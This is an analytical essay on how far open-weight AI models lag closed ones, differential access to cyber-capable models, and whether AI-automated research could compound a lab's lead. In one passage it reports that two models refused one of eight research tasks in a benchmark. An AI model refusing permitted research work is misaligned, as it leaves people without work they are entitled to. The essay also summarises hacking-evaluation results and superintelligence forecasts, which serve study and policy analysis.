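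These organisations benefit from repairs to shared software only once they install them. A hospital has to test each update and may be unable to switch its systems off to install it. Once a repair is public, attackers can learn about the flaw from it, so a hospital that takes a year to update could be worse off than before. Repairs to Windows or Linux also cannot correct weak passwords or a program that its maker has abandoned. *The dual use gap* points out that attackers can choose among weak targets, while "defense has to work in each specific messy environment".

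Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install those tools, rather than give every hospital a frontier model. Security companies that already serve thousands of customers could reach many of these defenders quickly. The market is unlikely to do this by itself, because small organisations with old equipment are unattractive customers. A programme at the US health research agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call the companies' own schemes important but limited in scope, and ask the federal government to lead.

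Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, including some in power, water and healthcare. It estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a reasonable way to ration access, but it rules out nearly every individual hospital. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had them. Its free scanning service doesn't fill this gap. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page describes the service as built for projects that can already keep up with serious reports, and notes that many can't.

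Foreign organisations are in a similar position. The June expansion covered more than 15 countries. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and that Anthropic had offered the European Union access, but the rest of the world was shut out. A clinic in Kenya still benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but a tax office that runs on locally written software benefits much less because nobody with the strongest model is examining that code.

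### Who chooses the defenders

Critics also object that a private company decided whom to protect first. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to Anthropic's models, were all launch partners. They were also obvious choices on security grounds because so many organisations run their software, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic weighed security against its business ties. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a British defence research institute, asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse the excluded have. She accepts that there are reasonable arguments for graded release and wants developers and governments to agree on common public rules. Handing the choice to a government would not be enough to make the criteria public, because the United States now uses a classified threshold to decide which models it sees before release.

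Anthropic wrote at the launch that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this work. In October the company replaced the original partnership with three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply. This is more open than access by invitation, but Anthropic still decides which teams are accepted.

The Stimson Center objects more broadly that restricting models concentrates control over AI in a few companies and government agencies, and draws money and attention away from repairing software. Hurel likewise worries that the focus on frontier models leaves basic measures undone, such as secure logins and protection against fraudulent emails. The R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* similarly argues that defenders must find and repair flaws whatever attackers use.

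The neglect is real, as shown by the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. But restricting Mythos probably did not cause this, because withholding a model costs the government almost nothing. The argument about attention is more plausible, though hard to test.

These critics and the supporters of differential access disagree less than it seems. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos, and Ee and Kraprayoon agree that a head start without a plan is wasted. They compare such a head start to China's zero-Covid policy, which kept the virus out for two years, but too few elderly people got vaccinated in that time, and many died when the policy ended.

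### Gaps that follow one another

Differential access depends on each gap closing, but a new model can open another before that happens. Anthropic's October tiers cover its future models as well as Mythos, so the same organisations could stay ahead continuously, as closed models have stayed ahead of open-weight ones. This may be acceptable for security work, provided that those organisations keep repairing software that other people use.

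Ee and Kraprayoon expect similar delays for other capabilities that developers already monitor, including biology, persuasion and AI research. The case for a head start is weaker for these capabilities. A company that gets a better model for AI research first has no shared flaws to fix for others, and can use the time to build the next model.

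## How large the gaps are and whether they are widening

The four views differ on how long a capability gap lasts, and measurements of AI models can settle part of that dispute. Estimates from 2026 put open-weight models one to ten months behind closed ones. Much of this spread comes from the tests and dates researchers chose. Estimates for a single model, GLM-5.2, ranged from three weeks to seven months behind, depending on who measured it and how.

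### Lag and distance since 2025

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models lagged the best closed models by an average of three months and about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) put the gap at four months and eight points the following May. This increase is too small to mean much, because Epoch AI re-estimates its scores as new results come in, keeping only Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 144 in the October data, about six points below GPT-5, but 147 in the 2026 data, only three points below.

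Epoch AI also publishes a dated score for each model, so readers can compare the lag and the distance over time. In this table, a model's lag is how much earlier a closed model first scored at least as high, and its distance is how many points it scored below the best closed model on sale at the time.

| Leading open-weight model | Announced | Lag in months | Distance in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
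| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

Most of these lags are longer than Epoch AI's averages because they leave out its allowance for statistical error. They are also rough, since the 90% interval for Kimi K3's score is five points wide and the frontier currently takes more than four months to rise five points.

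Between December 2025 and April 2026, the lag fell from 7.5 to 5.0 months, but the distance grew from 6.6 to 7.6 points. The distance can grow while the lag shrinks because it also depends on how fast the frontier advances.

According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by six points a year before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and has risen by 14 points a year since. A follower one year behind trailed by six points at the old rate, while one only six months behind trails by seven at the new rate. The eight-point gap that Epoch AI measured in May 2026 equals about seven months of progress now, but would have equaled 16 months at the old rate. An institution that relied on open-weight models in April 2026 was therefore getting each new capability after a shorter delay than in December, but its models were more points behind the best closed model.

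Whether the gap seems to be widening also depends on the starting date. R1 came out only a month after the first closed model to score as high, so almost any trend that starts there shows a growing lag. The lag shrinks if the trend starts in December 2025. The gap has clearly grown since early 2025, but in 2026 it has gone up and down. Mozilla still put it at five points on 1 September.

### Releases come in steps

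Raschka measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, designed to compare models over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed.

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released. If Moonshot released them on 27 July, as planned, the lag would have reached about 195 days by early November, unless a better open-weight model had come out in the meantime. K3.1 Pro then cut the lag to 64 days, so the lag measured the day before its release could have been about three times the lag measured the day after.

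The measured gap also depends on which release date a researcher counts. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on hacking tests at launch but held back the weights for two weeks of safety checks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An institution that wants to run the model on its own computers has to wait for the weights.

Extending a trend line is risky because progress comes in steps. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted the result and repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, where the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On the predicted day, Raschka found the best open-weight model three months behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka used a different index, but the gap had not closed.

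Moonshot caught up with Claude Mythos Preview slightly sooner than scaling01 had forecast, which was around 23 December 2026. Mythos Preview isn't on Raschka's chart, but scaling01 estimated that it was close to Claude Fable 5 in ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 when its weights came out on 4 November, less than five months after Fable 5's launch.

### Cyber capabilities

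The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen suit a technically trained person who knows little about security, 25 suit somebody with one to three years of experience in the field, 19 suit somebody with three to ten years, and eight suit experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

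The other test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. The network has no defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

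AISI concludes from the two tests that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. But AISI matched GLM-5.2 only with closed models released up to February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

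In July, Kimi K3 still trailed the best American models on cyber tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, while GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. In another test, each model tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models managed to run any code they wanted in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

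In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's cyber index. GLM-5.3 launched in August, so it matched the closed frontier of January or February, before the April jump. The two institutes' figures are therefore compatible. The lag had been shrinking until the closed models jumped ahead, and by August the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index had still not caught up with that jump.

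Open-weight models are cheaper to run, which narrows the gap for an institution with a fixed budget because it can afford more attempts at a task. According to AISI, one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But more attempts don't help with a step that the model can never complete.

### Public and private tests

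Public tests overstate the ability of models whose developers train for them, so the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) keeps some of its tests private. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro appeared to match Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months older. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

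To combine many tests into one score, CAISI treats models like students and tasks like exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task that best fit all the results, then scales ability so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

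CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the measured gap depends on the test. GLM-5.2 scored 99% on a set of school mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On graduate-level science questions, the scores were 91% and 96%. But on PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Training on public questions may not explain all of this contrast, because PortBench is also much harder, and it is difficult to tell which model is better from a test on which they all score near the maximum.

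In spring 2026, open-weight models lagged closed models by eight to ten months on eight private benchmarks and by four to six months on nine public ones. The lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass a given score. The private figure may be slightly too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

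All of these differences show up in the measurements of GLM-5.2:

| Measurement | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim for coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, 70 cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
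| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |
| Epoch AI, no allowance for error | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months |

Z.ai's figure is the least reliable, since the company was advertising its product. The Artificial Analysis figure is lower than the other general ones partly because, as scaling01 points out, 58% of that index comes from agent work and short coding problems, on which Chinese labs do well. Six to seven months is the best estimate of GLM-5.2's overall lag, and three to four months is a fairer estimate for everyday coding.

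The lag is also long in some other skills. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on advanced mathematics. Institutions with little hardware wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year.

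### The gap between the United States and China

Commentators often confuse the gap between open and closed models with the gap between China and the United States. For example, the Tom's Hardware headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* presents Mozilla's estimate of the open–closed lag as a lag between the two countries. The two gaps overlap because the best open-weight models are currently Chinese and the best closed ones are American. In July 2024, however, the best open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which scored nearly four ECI points higher than Alibaba's Qwen2-72B.

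American companies still publish open-weight models, but these are further behind the closed frontier than Chinese ones. Raschka found that on 3 December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. China therefore leads the United States in open-weight models by about three months. A ministry that needs to run a model on its own computers but is not allowed to use a Chinese one faces a lag of about six months instead of three.

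Epoch AI compared the best US and Chinese models, open or closed, and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI estimates a gap of about eight months. Both figures exceed the three months by which Epoch AI found open models trailed closed ones over much the same period, partly because Meta's models kept that gap small before Chinese labs took the lead in open models.

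Kimi K3 convinced some observers that this gap had vanished. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to K3's first place in tests of web-page coding. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months. scaling01 found a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but the lag on the ECI was more than four months. K3 was also far behind in the British and American hacking tests published a week after its launch. It had caught up in some kinds of coding, which matters a great deal to software companies, but not in general.

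Small percentage gaps can also be misleading. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that an annual survey of AI had found the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. Readers can't convert such a figure into a time lag without knowing how fast scores rise. For example, Kimi K3's ECI score was 3% below that of Claude Fable 5, but an American model had passed K3's level more than four months earlier.

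National averages don't show the large gaps between companies in the same country. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI, behind only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The best models from Google, Meta and xAI scored between 153.9 and 154.6. The American lead at that time therefore depended on two companies and could have disappeared if both had slowed down.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

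None of these studies measures a lab's internal models. Epoch AI lists an AI mathematician from Google DeepMind as "unreleased" and gives it no score. Raschka warns that labs may have reached the scores on his chart earlier with private models. The lags above therefore cover only models that institutions outside the labs can obtain, and they understate how far those institutions are behind the labs' own staff.

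Labs have disclosed very little about how long they use models before releasing them. GPT-4's release came 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview 105 days before the general release of Fable 5, which is probably a smaller relative. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos Preview finished training in mid-February, 114 days before Fable 5's general release.

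Fable 5's delay in 2026 was about half as long as GPT-4's in calendar time. But the leading labs now release models about four times as often, so GPT-4's delay lasted about one release cycle and Fable 5's lasted more than two. Staff therefore had a longer head start in 2026 when measured in release cycles, although two models are not enough to establish a trend.

The disclosed dates give a rough estimate of more than eight months for the full gap between a lab and an institution that relies on open-weight models. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview in February, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open-weight model on Raschka's chart to score above Fable 5, came out in November. The gap from Fable 5's own release was less than five months. The longer estimate is rough because the February date is uncertain and Fable 5 stands in for Mythos Preview.

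There may have been a similar delay later in the year. In July, scaling01 suggested that Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up partly because American labs were holding back stronger models, and presumed that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had already finished training. Fable 5.1 came out around the start of September. If scaling01 was right, comparing public models in July understated Anthropic's lead by at least six weeks.

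An unreleased model isn't necessarily far ahead in everything, though. CAISI tested Mythos Preview while only selected partners could use it. The model scored 57% at developing attacks from known software flaws, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had put on sale 16 days after Mythos Preview's launch. Mythos Preview scored 80% on PortBench, against 78% for GPT-5.5, and 66% on a set of hacking puzzles, against 71%. A bank that could buy GPT-5.5 but not Mythos Preview was therefore well behind in one important skill, but in little else that CAISI tested.

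### What would show that the gap is widening

The clearest public sign of a widening gap would be a growing distance between the best closed model and each new open-weight leader on the day its weights are released. Comparing models on that day removes the effect of the wait between releases. GLM-5.2 launched 10.5 ECI points behind and Kimi K3 only 5.2 behind, so one large gap would not establish a trend. Three leaders in a row launching more than ten points behind would be good evidence, especially if private tests showed the same pattern.

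The time open-weight models take to pass a particular closed model would be another sign. On Raschka's chart, they passed Fable 5 in just under five months and matched Fable 5.1 in about two. If they needed eight or nine months to pass Fable 5.2, they would be slowing down relative to closed models. But a single model that is hard to match could also cause such a delay, as GPT-4 did, so it would take two or three slow catch-ups to establish a slowdown.

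If the gap grew because labs kept their models internal for longer, neither sign would reveal it. A later release might score far above the trend of 14 points a year, but the lab's staff would already have had the advantage for months. To see the gap earlier, outsiders would need to know when each model finished training, went into internal use and reached customers. OpenAI disclosed when GPT-4 finished training, and Anthropic disclosed when Mythos Preview went into internal use, so even the two best-documented cases can't be compared exactly.

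## Whether automated AI research would turn months of lag into generations

For most of 2026, open-weight models were three to seven months behind closed ones, which is between half a generation and a full generation at the current rate of progress. The same lag would mean a much larger gap in capability if AI systems did much of the work of building better AI. People who expect small leads to compound think this will happen and that followers won't share in the speedup. Those who expect capability to spread either doubt that research will speed up that much or think followers would soon speed up too.

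### What a lag is worth when research speeds up

Suppose the leader's research runs s times as fast as it does today. A follower with a lag of L months is then behind by

distance = L × s

where the distance is in months of progress at today's pace. A four-month lag is worth four months of progress if s is 1, 12 months if s is 3, and 40 months if s is 10. A generation takes about seven and a half months at today's pace, so these distances are about half a generation, one and a half, and more than five. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles with every 5.5 months of progress at today's pace, as Mozilla estimated, the leader could handle tasks 1.7, 4.5 or 155 times as long as the follower could.

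The formula applies to an institution that receives each of the leader's models four months late. An institution that never receives them depends on some other developer, whose research runs at its own speed, f. If it starts L months behind, then T months after the leader speeds up it is behind by

distance = L + (s − f) × T

The two institutions compare as follows after one year, if both start four months behind and the other developer stays at today's pace:

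| Speed of the leader's research | Distance with the leader's models four months late | Distance without the leader's models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (today's pace) | 4 months of progress | 4 months of progress |
| 3 | 12 months | 28 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 112 months |

An institution with late access stops falling further behind after the first four months, while one without access keeps falling behind for as long as the leader stays faster. If the leader's research then fell back to today's pace, within four months the institution with late access would again be only four months of progress behind. The other would remain 112 months behind until its supplier outpaced the leader.

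A rival lab's position depends on whether it can reproduce the speed-up. Suppose research accelerates once a lab has AI of a certain strength, and the rival reaches that strength four months after the leader. The leader pulls away during those four months, and then the rival accelerates too. The distance then stays at 4 × s and the lag stays at four months, like the two cars in Kokotajlo's correction of his own argument. One jump in speed can therefore open a gap of several generations, but the gap keeps widening only if the leader's speed keeps rising or the rival fails to speed up.

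### Speed that keeps rising

The AI Futures Model, a set of forecasting equations from a group that Kokotajlo leads, describes a case where the speed does keep rising. It expresses AI's contribution as an uplift, the number of times faster AI software research goes with AI's help than without it. On one path through the model, insiders at the leading lab and outsiders with older models would have these uplifts:

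| Date | Strongest AI inside the lab | Insiders | Outsiders three months behind | Outsiders six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | Can do all of the lab's coding | 2.8x | about 2x | about 1.5x |
| February 2029 | Beats top experts at nearly all mental work | 84x | 9x | 3.3x |
| May 2029 | Superintelligence | 1,700x | 84x | 9x |

Outsiders get the uplift that insiders had three or six months earlier, which is why 84 and 9 appear in both of the last two rows. The outsiders' figures for June 2028 are guesses. With a three-month delay, insiders have 1.4 times the outsiders' uplift in June 2028, nine times in February 2029 and 20 times in May.

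When the speed changes this quickly, L × s exaggerates the distance because it applies the latest speed to the whole lag. At an uplift of 84, three months would equal 21 years of unaided research. But insiders would have started those three months at an uplift of nine. If it rose smoothly from 9 to 84, they would have done the equivalent of about eight years of unaided research.

The table makes the strong assumption that outsiders get every AI model after a fixed delay and can use it as freely as the lab's staff, with no chip shortages or safeguards to limit them. It also measures uplift in software research, where AI probably helps most. Most outside institutions do other work, such as policy analysis or inspecting companies, so the table overstates how far they would fall behind. The table's dates are early even for this forecasting model. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives the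 model's median date for superintelligence as mid-2030, more than a year later than the date in the table.

### Google's two accounts

Labs already use AI throughout their research. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that some participants at an expert workshop in July 2025 took this as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of the software tools that researchers had always used.

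Google's evidence supports both sides. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI had automated some parts of the work. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reported that the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, though Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

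On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) connects this with the four Gemini 4 models that Google launched that autumn. According to Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he made the remarks to the Financial Times and also credited self-improvement with the lab's better standing against its competitors.

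Both accounts could be true. AI may have started to speed up the lab's work after the October report, or AI may contribute a lot without changing the overall rate. The October report is better evidence about s because it addressed the rate directly, while frequent releases can also come from splitting the same progress into smaller steps. Kavukcuoglu also had a commercial reason to make the lab sound fast. But the October finding covers one company over a period that ended before the latest models, so it can't rule out an acceleration that began in the autumn.

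Simple arithmetic explains how AI can write most of a lab's code and barely change its speed. If AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast, and each part has to wait for the others, then

s = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If coding takes half of a project's time, making it ten times as fast gives an s of 1.8, and making it instantaneous gives only 2. To reach an s of 10, AI would have to speed up more than 90% of the work, including choosing experiments and waiting for their results.

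METR's measurements suggest a higher s than Google's report does. METR found that progress has roughly doubled in speed, so a four-month lag would now equal about eight months at the earlier pace. That measurement covers progress from all causes, including bigger budgets. The cause doesn't affect the size of the gap today, but it affects how long the acceleration can last and who benefits from it. The acceleration from reasoning models came from a training method that rivals soon copied. Rivals would find it harder to copy an acceleration that came from a model the leader never released.

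### Whether AI can choose good experiments

Once AI has automated the coding, much of the remaining work in AI research is deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Researchers call this skill taste. It affects the speed of research because every experiment uses chips, and a lab that chooses its experiments twice as well needs only half as many to learn the same thing. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* quotes *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, which assumed that without better choices research would hit "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks".

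Jaffe and Sherburn built eight research tasks to measure this skill separately from coding. The tasks include choosing training data, training language models and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI under test describes an experiment in words. A second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment on one H100 chip and reports the result. The first AI then plans the next experiment, and this repeats until the run has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

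Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave them the same budgets and coding assistant. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt served as the baseline. If the expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a given score and a model needed 10, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with only 0.07 for OpenAI's earlier o1. A run by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

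That trend gives another estimate of how much a lag sets a lab back. If the multiplier doubles every three months, a lab using a model four months older than the leader's needs 2^(4/3), or about 2.5, times as much chip time to get the same results. Before December 2025, it would have needed only about 1.2 times as much with the same lag. The interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to five months, so the lab could now need anywhere from 1.7 to five times as much chip time.

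A second measure shows no acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored chip time and compared only final scores, they found that the models' results relative to the experts' had doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period. Recent models reach a good result much sooner, but their final scores have kept improving at the old rate. A lab gains a lot from such models if it wants many small improvements quickly, but less if it is looking for a result beyond anything its experts could find.

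The tasks are also easier than real research. Each needs only one chip and has a quick, reliable score, whereas researchers at a lab often have to work out whether they are making progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score in four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, chance could explain either fall. The experts had never tried the versions without a visible score, and might also have done worse on them. The models were bad at judging whether a small improvement was real. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that, a check that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely made.

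Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found combinations and modifications of published methods but no new component. This is weaker evidence against automated research than it sounds, because the human experts didn't invent anything in their 40 hours either. A task this small probably can't show who would invent something as important as the transformer.

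Other tests compare AI's judgement with that of researchers, and AI does worse on them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another researcher. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models matched the broad directions but did much worse on the specific approaches. Both tests reward agreement with people, so an AI with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks. They still suggest that AI has progressed further at carrying out a chosen line of research than at choosing one.

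When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend in taste into the AI Futures Model, the estimated chance that better taste could sustain an accelerating loop without more chips rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations because they depend on taste improving as fast on a lab's largest projects as on a single chip.

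### Compute for experiments

Chips are the most obvious limit on s. Even a perfect researcher needs them to test ideas, and a lab can't double its data centres in a week. i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI*, a summary of a Google DeepMind paper, describes how self-improvement might flatten into an S-curve once experiments or chip production fail to keep pace.

A shortage of chips would slow most followers more than it would slow the leader. If a lab has a tenth of the leader's compute, and its model is four months older and needs 2.5 times the chip time for each result, the lab gets about a twenty-fifth as many results as the leader. Compute limits therefore make the leader less likely to get several generations ahead in a year, but they also make it harder for a poorer lab to catch up.

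A follower can make up some of the difference by letting its model think for longer between experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and the total cost rose by 53%. The gain equals about 1.4 months of progress on their trend, or roughly a third of a four-month lag, although the uncertainty interval includes no gain.

The follower could also buy access to the leader's newest public model and use it for research, but that model may not help with everything. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused to work on one of the eight TasteVal tasks.

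### Diminishing returns

Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Whether AI can keep speeding up research despite this depends on how quickly the difficulty grows. Suppose that each doubling of an AI's ability doubles the speed of research, but that the next doubling takes m times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes m/2 times as long as the one before. If m is below 2, progress accelerates, and if m is above 2, it slows even though AI does all the work.

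The table below shows the gap, in doublings, between a leader whose first doubling takes four months and a follower who takes the same path four months later.

| Difficulty of each new doubling | After the leader's first doubling | After its third | After its sixth | Time the leader needs for six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 13 months |
| m = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 24 months |
| m = 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | almost 7 years |

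In the first row, the leader's AI ends up more than eight times as able as the follower's, even though the lag is still four months. In the last row, the same lag makes little difference. Diminishing returns help followers more than any other limit does, because the leader runs into the hard problems while the follower is still on easier ones. Nobody knows m well enough to say which row applies. In TasteVal, early gains are fast but final scores improve slowly, which fits a high m within a single task, but a lab can switch tasks when it gets stuck.

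### Tests that take months

Some steps take the same time however good the researcher is. If a full-size training run takes three months and produces one generation, a leader that trains one model at a time can finish four generations a year. A generation now takes seven and a half months, so s can't exceed 2.5 under these assumptions. The leader could get past this limit if better research made each new model a larger improvement, or if it ran several trainings at once or improved an existing model in weeks. But followers wait the same three months for a training run, so the delay gives the leader no relative advantage.

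Tests outside the computer are slower still. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, an essay on AI agents in science, identifies validation as the new bottleneck there. A lab whose AI improved tenfold in a year would still have to wait for a drug trial. Its advantage over a university would therefore grow more slowly in medicine than in software, where it can check results within minutes.

These limits lead some researchers to expect a long wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Even this sceptical estimate leaves a considerable risk for anyone planning to rely on late access. If a 20% chance of an explosion means a 20% chance that s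 reaches 10, and s otherwise stays at 1, a four-month lag equals 11 months of progress on average, with nearly three-quarters of that average coming from the explosion case.

### What would settle it

The most direct test would measure how long a leading lab takes to halve the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance, with its supply of chips for experiments held constant. If that time fell to a third of its 2025 length and stayed there for a year, s would be at least 3 for this part of AI progress. If the time hardly changed even after the lab had automated nearly all its coding and experiment design, the bottlenecks would have kept automation from speeding up this progress much.

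The compounding view could be checked a year after Opus 5.5, when the best model would have a compute multiplier of about 37 on TasteVal's current trend, though the interval for the doubling time allows anything from 12 to about 300. If a model reached 37 and Google's internal index was still rising at its old rate, the choice of experiments would clearly not be limiting research. The compounding view would then lose its main explanation of how a four-month lead becomes a lead of several generations. If the index had started rising much faster without a matching increase in chips, that explanation would look right.

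The same measurement at a rival lab would show whether the speed-up spreads. If it does, the rival's rate should rise by the same factor some months later. The rival's rate should stay low if the leader's advantage compounds instead, at least while the leader keeps its best models internal. Labs hold nearly all the data for either test, and outsiders can't count on seeing it after Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment.

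## Whether the strongest models will stay on sale, and who decides

If AI research speeds up, an institution that gets each new model a few months late will fall behind by a limited amount, but one that can't get them at all will keep falling further behind. Developers used to decide by themselves which models to sell. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a leading model to selected users first, and a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw one of its models for almost three weeks.

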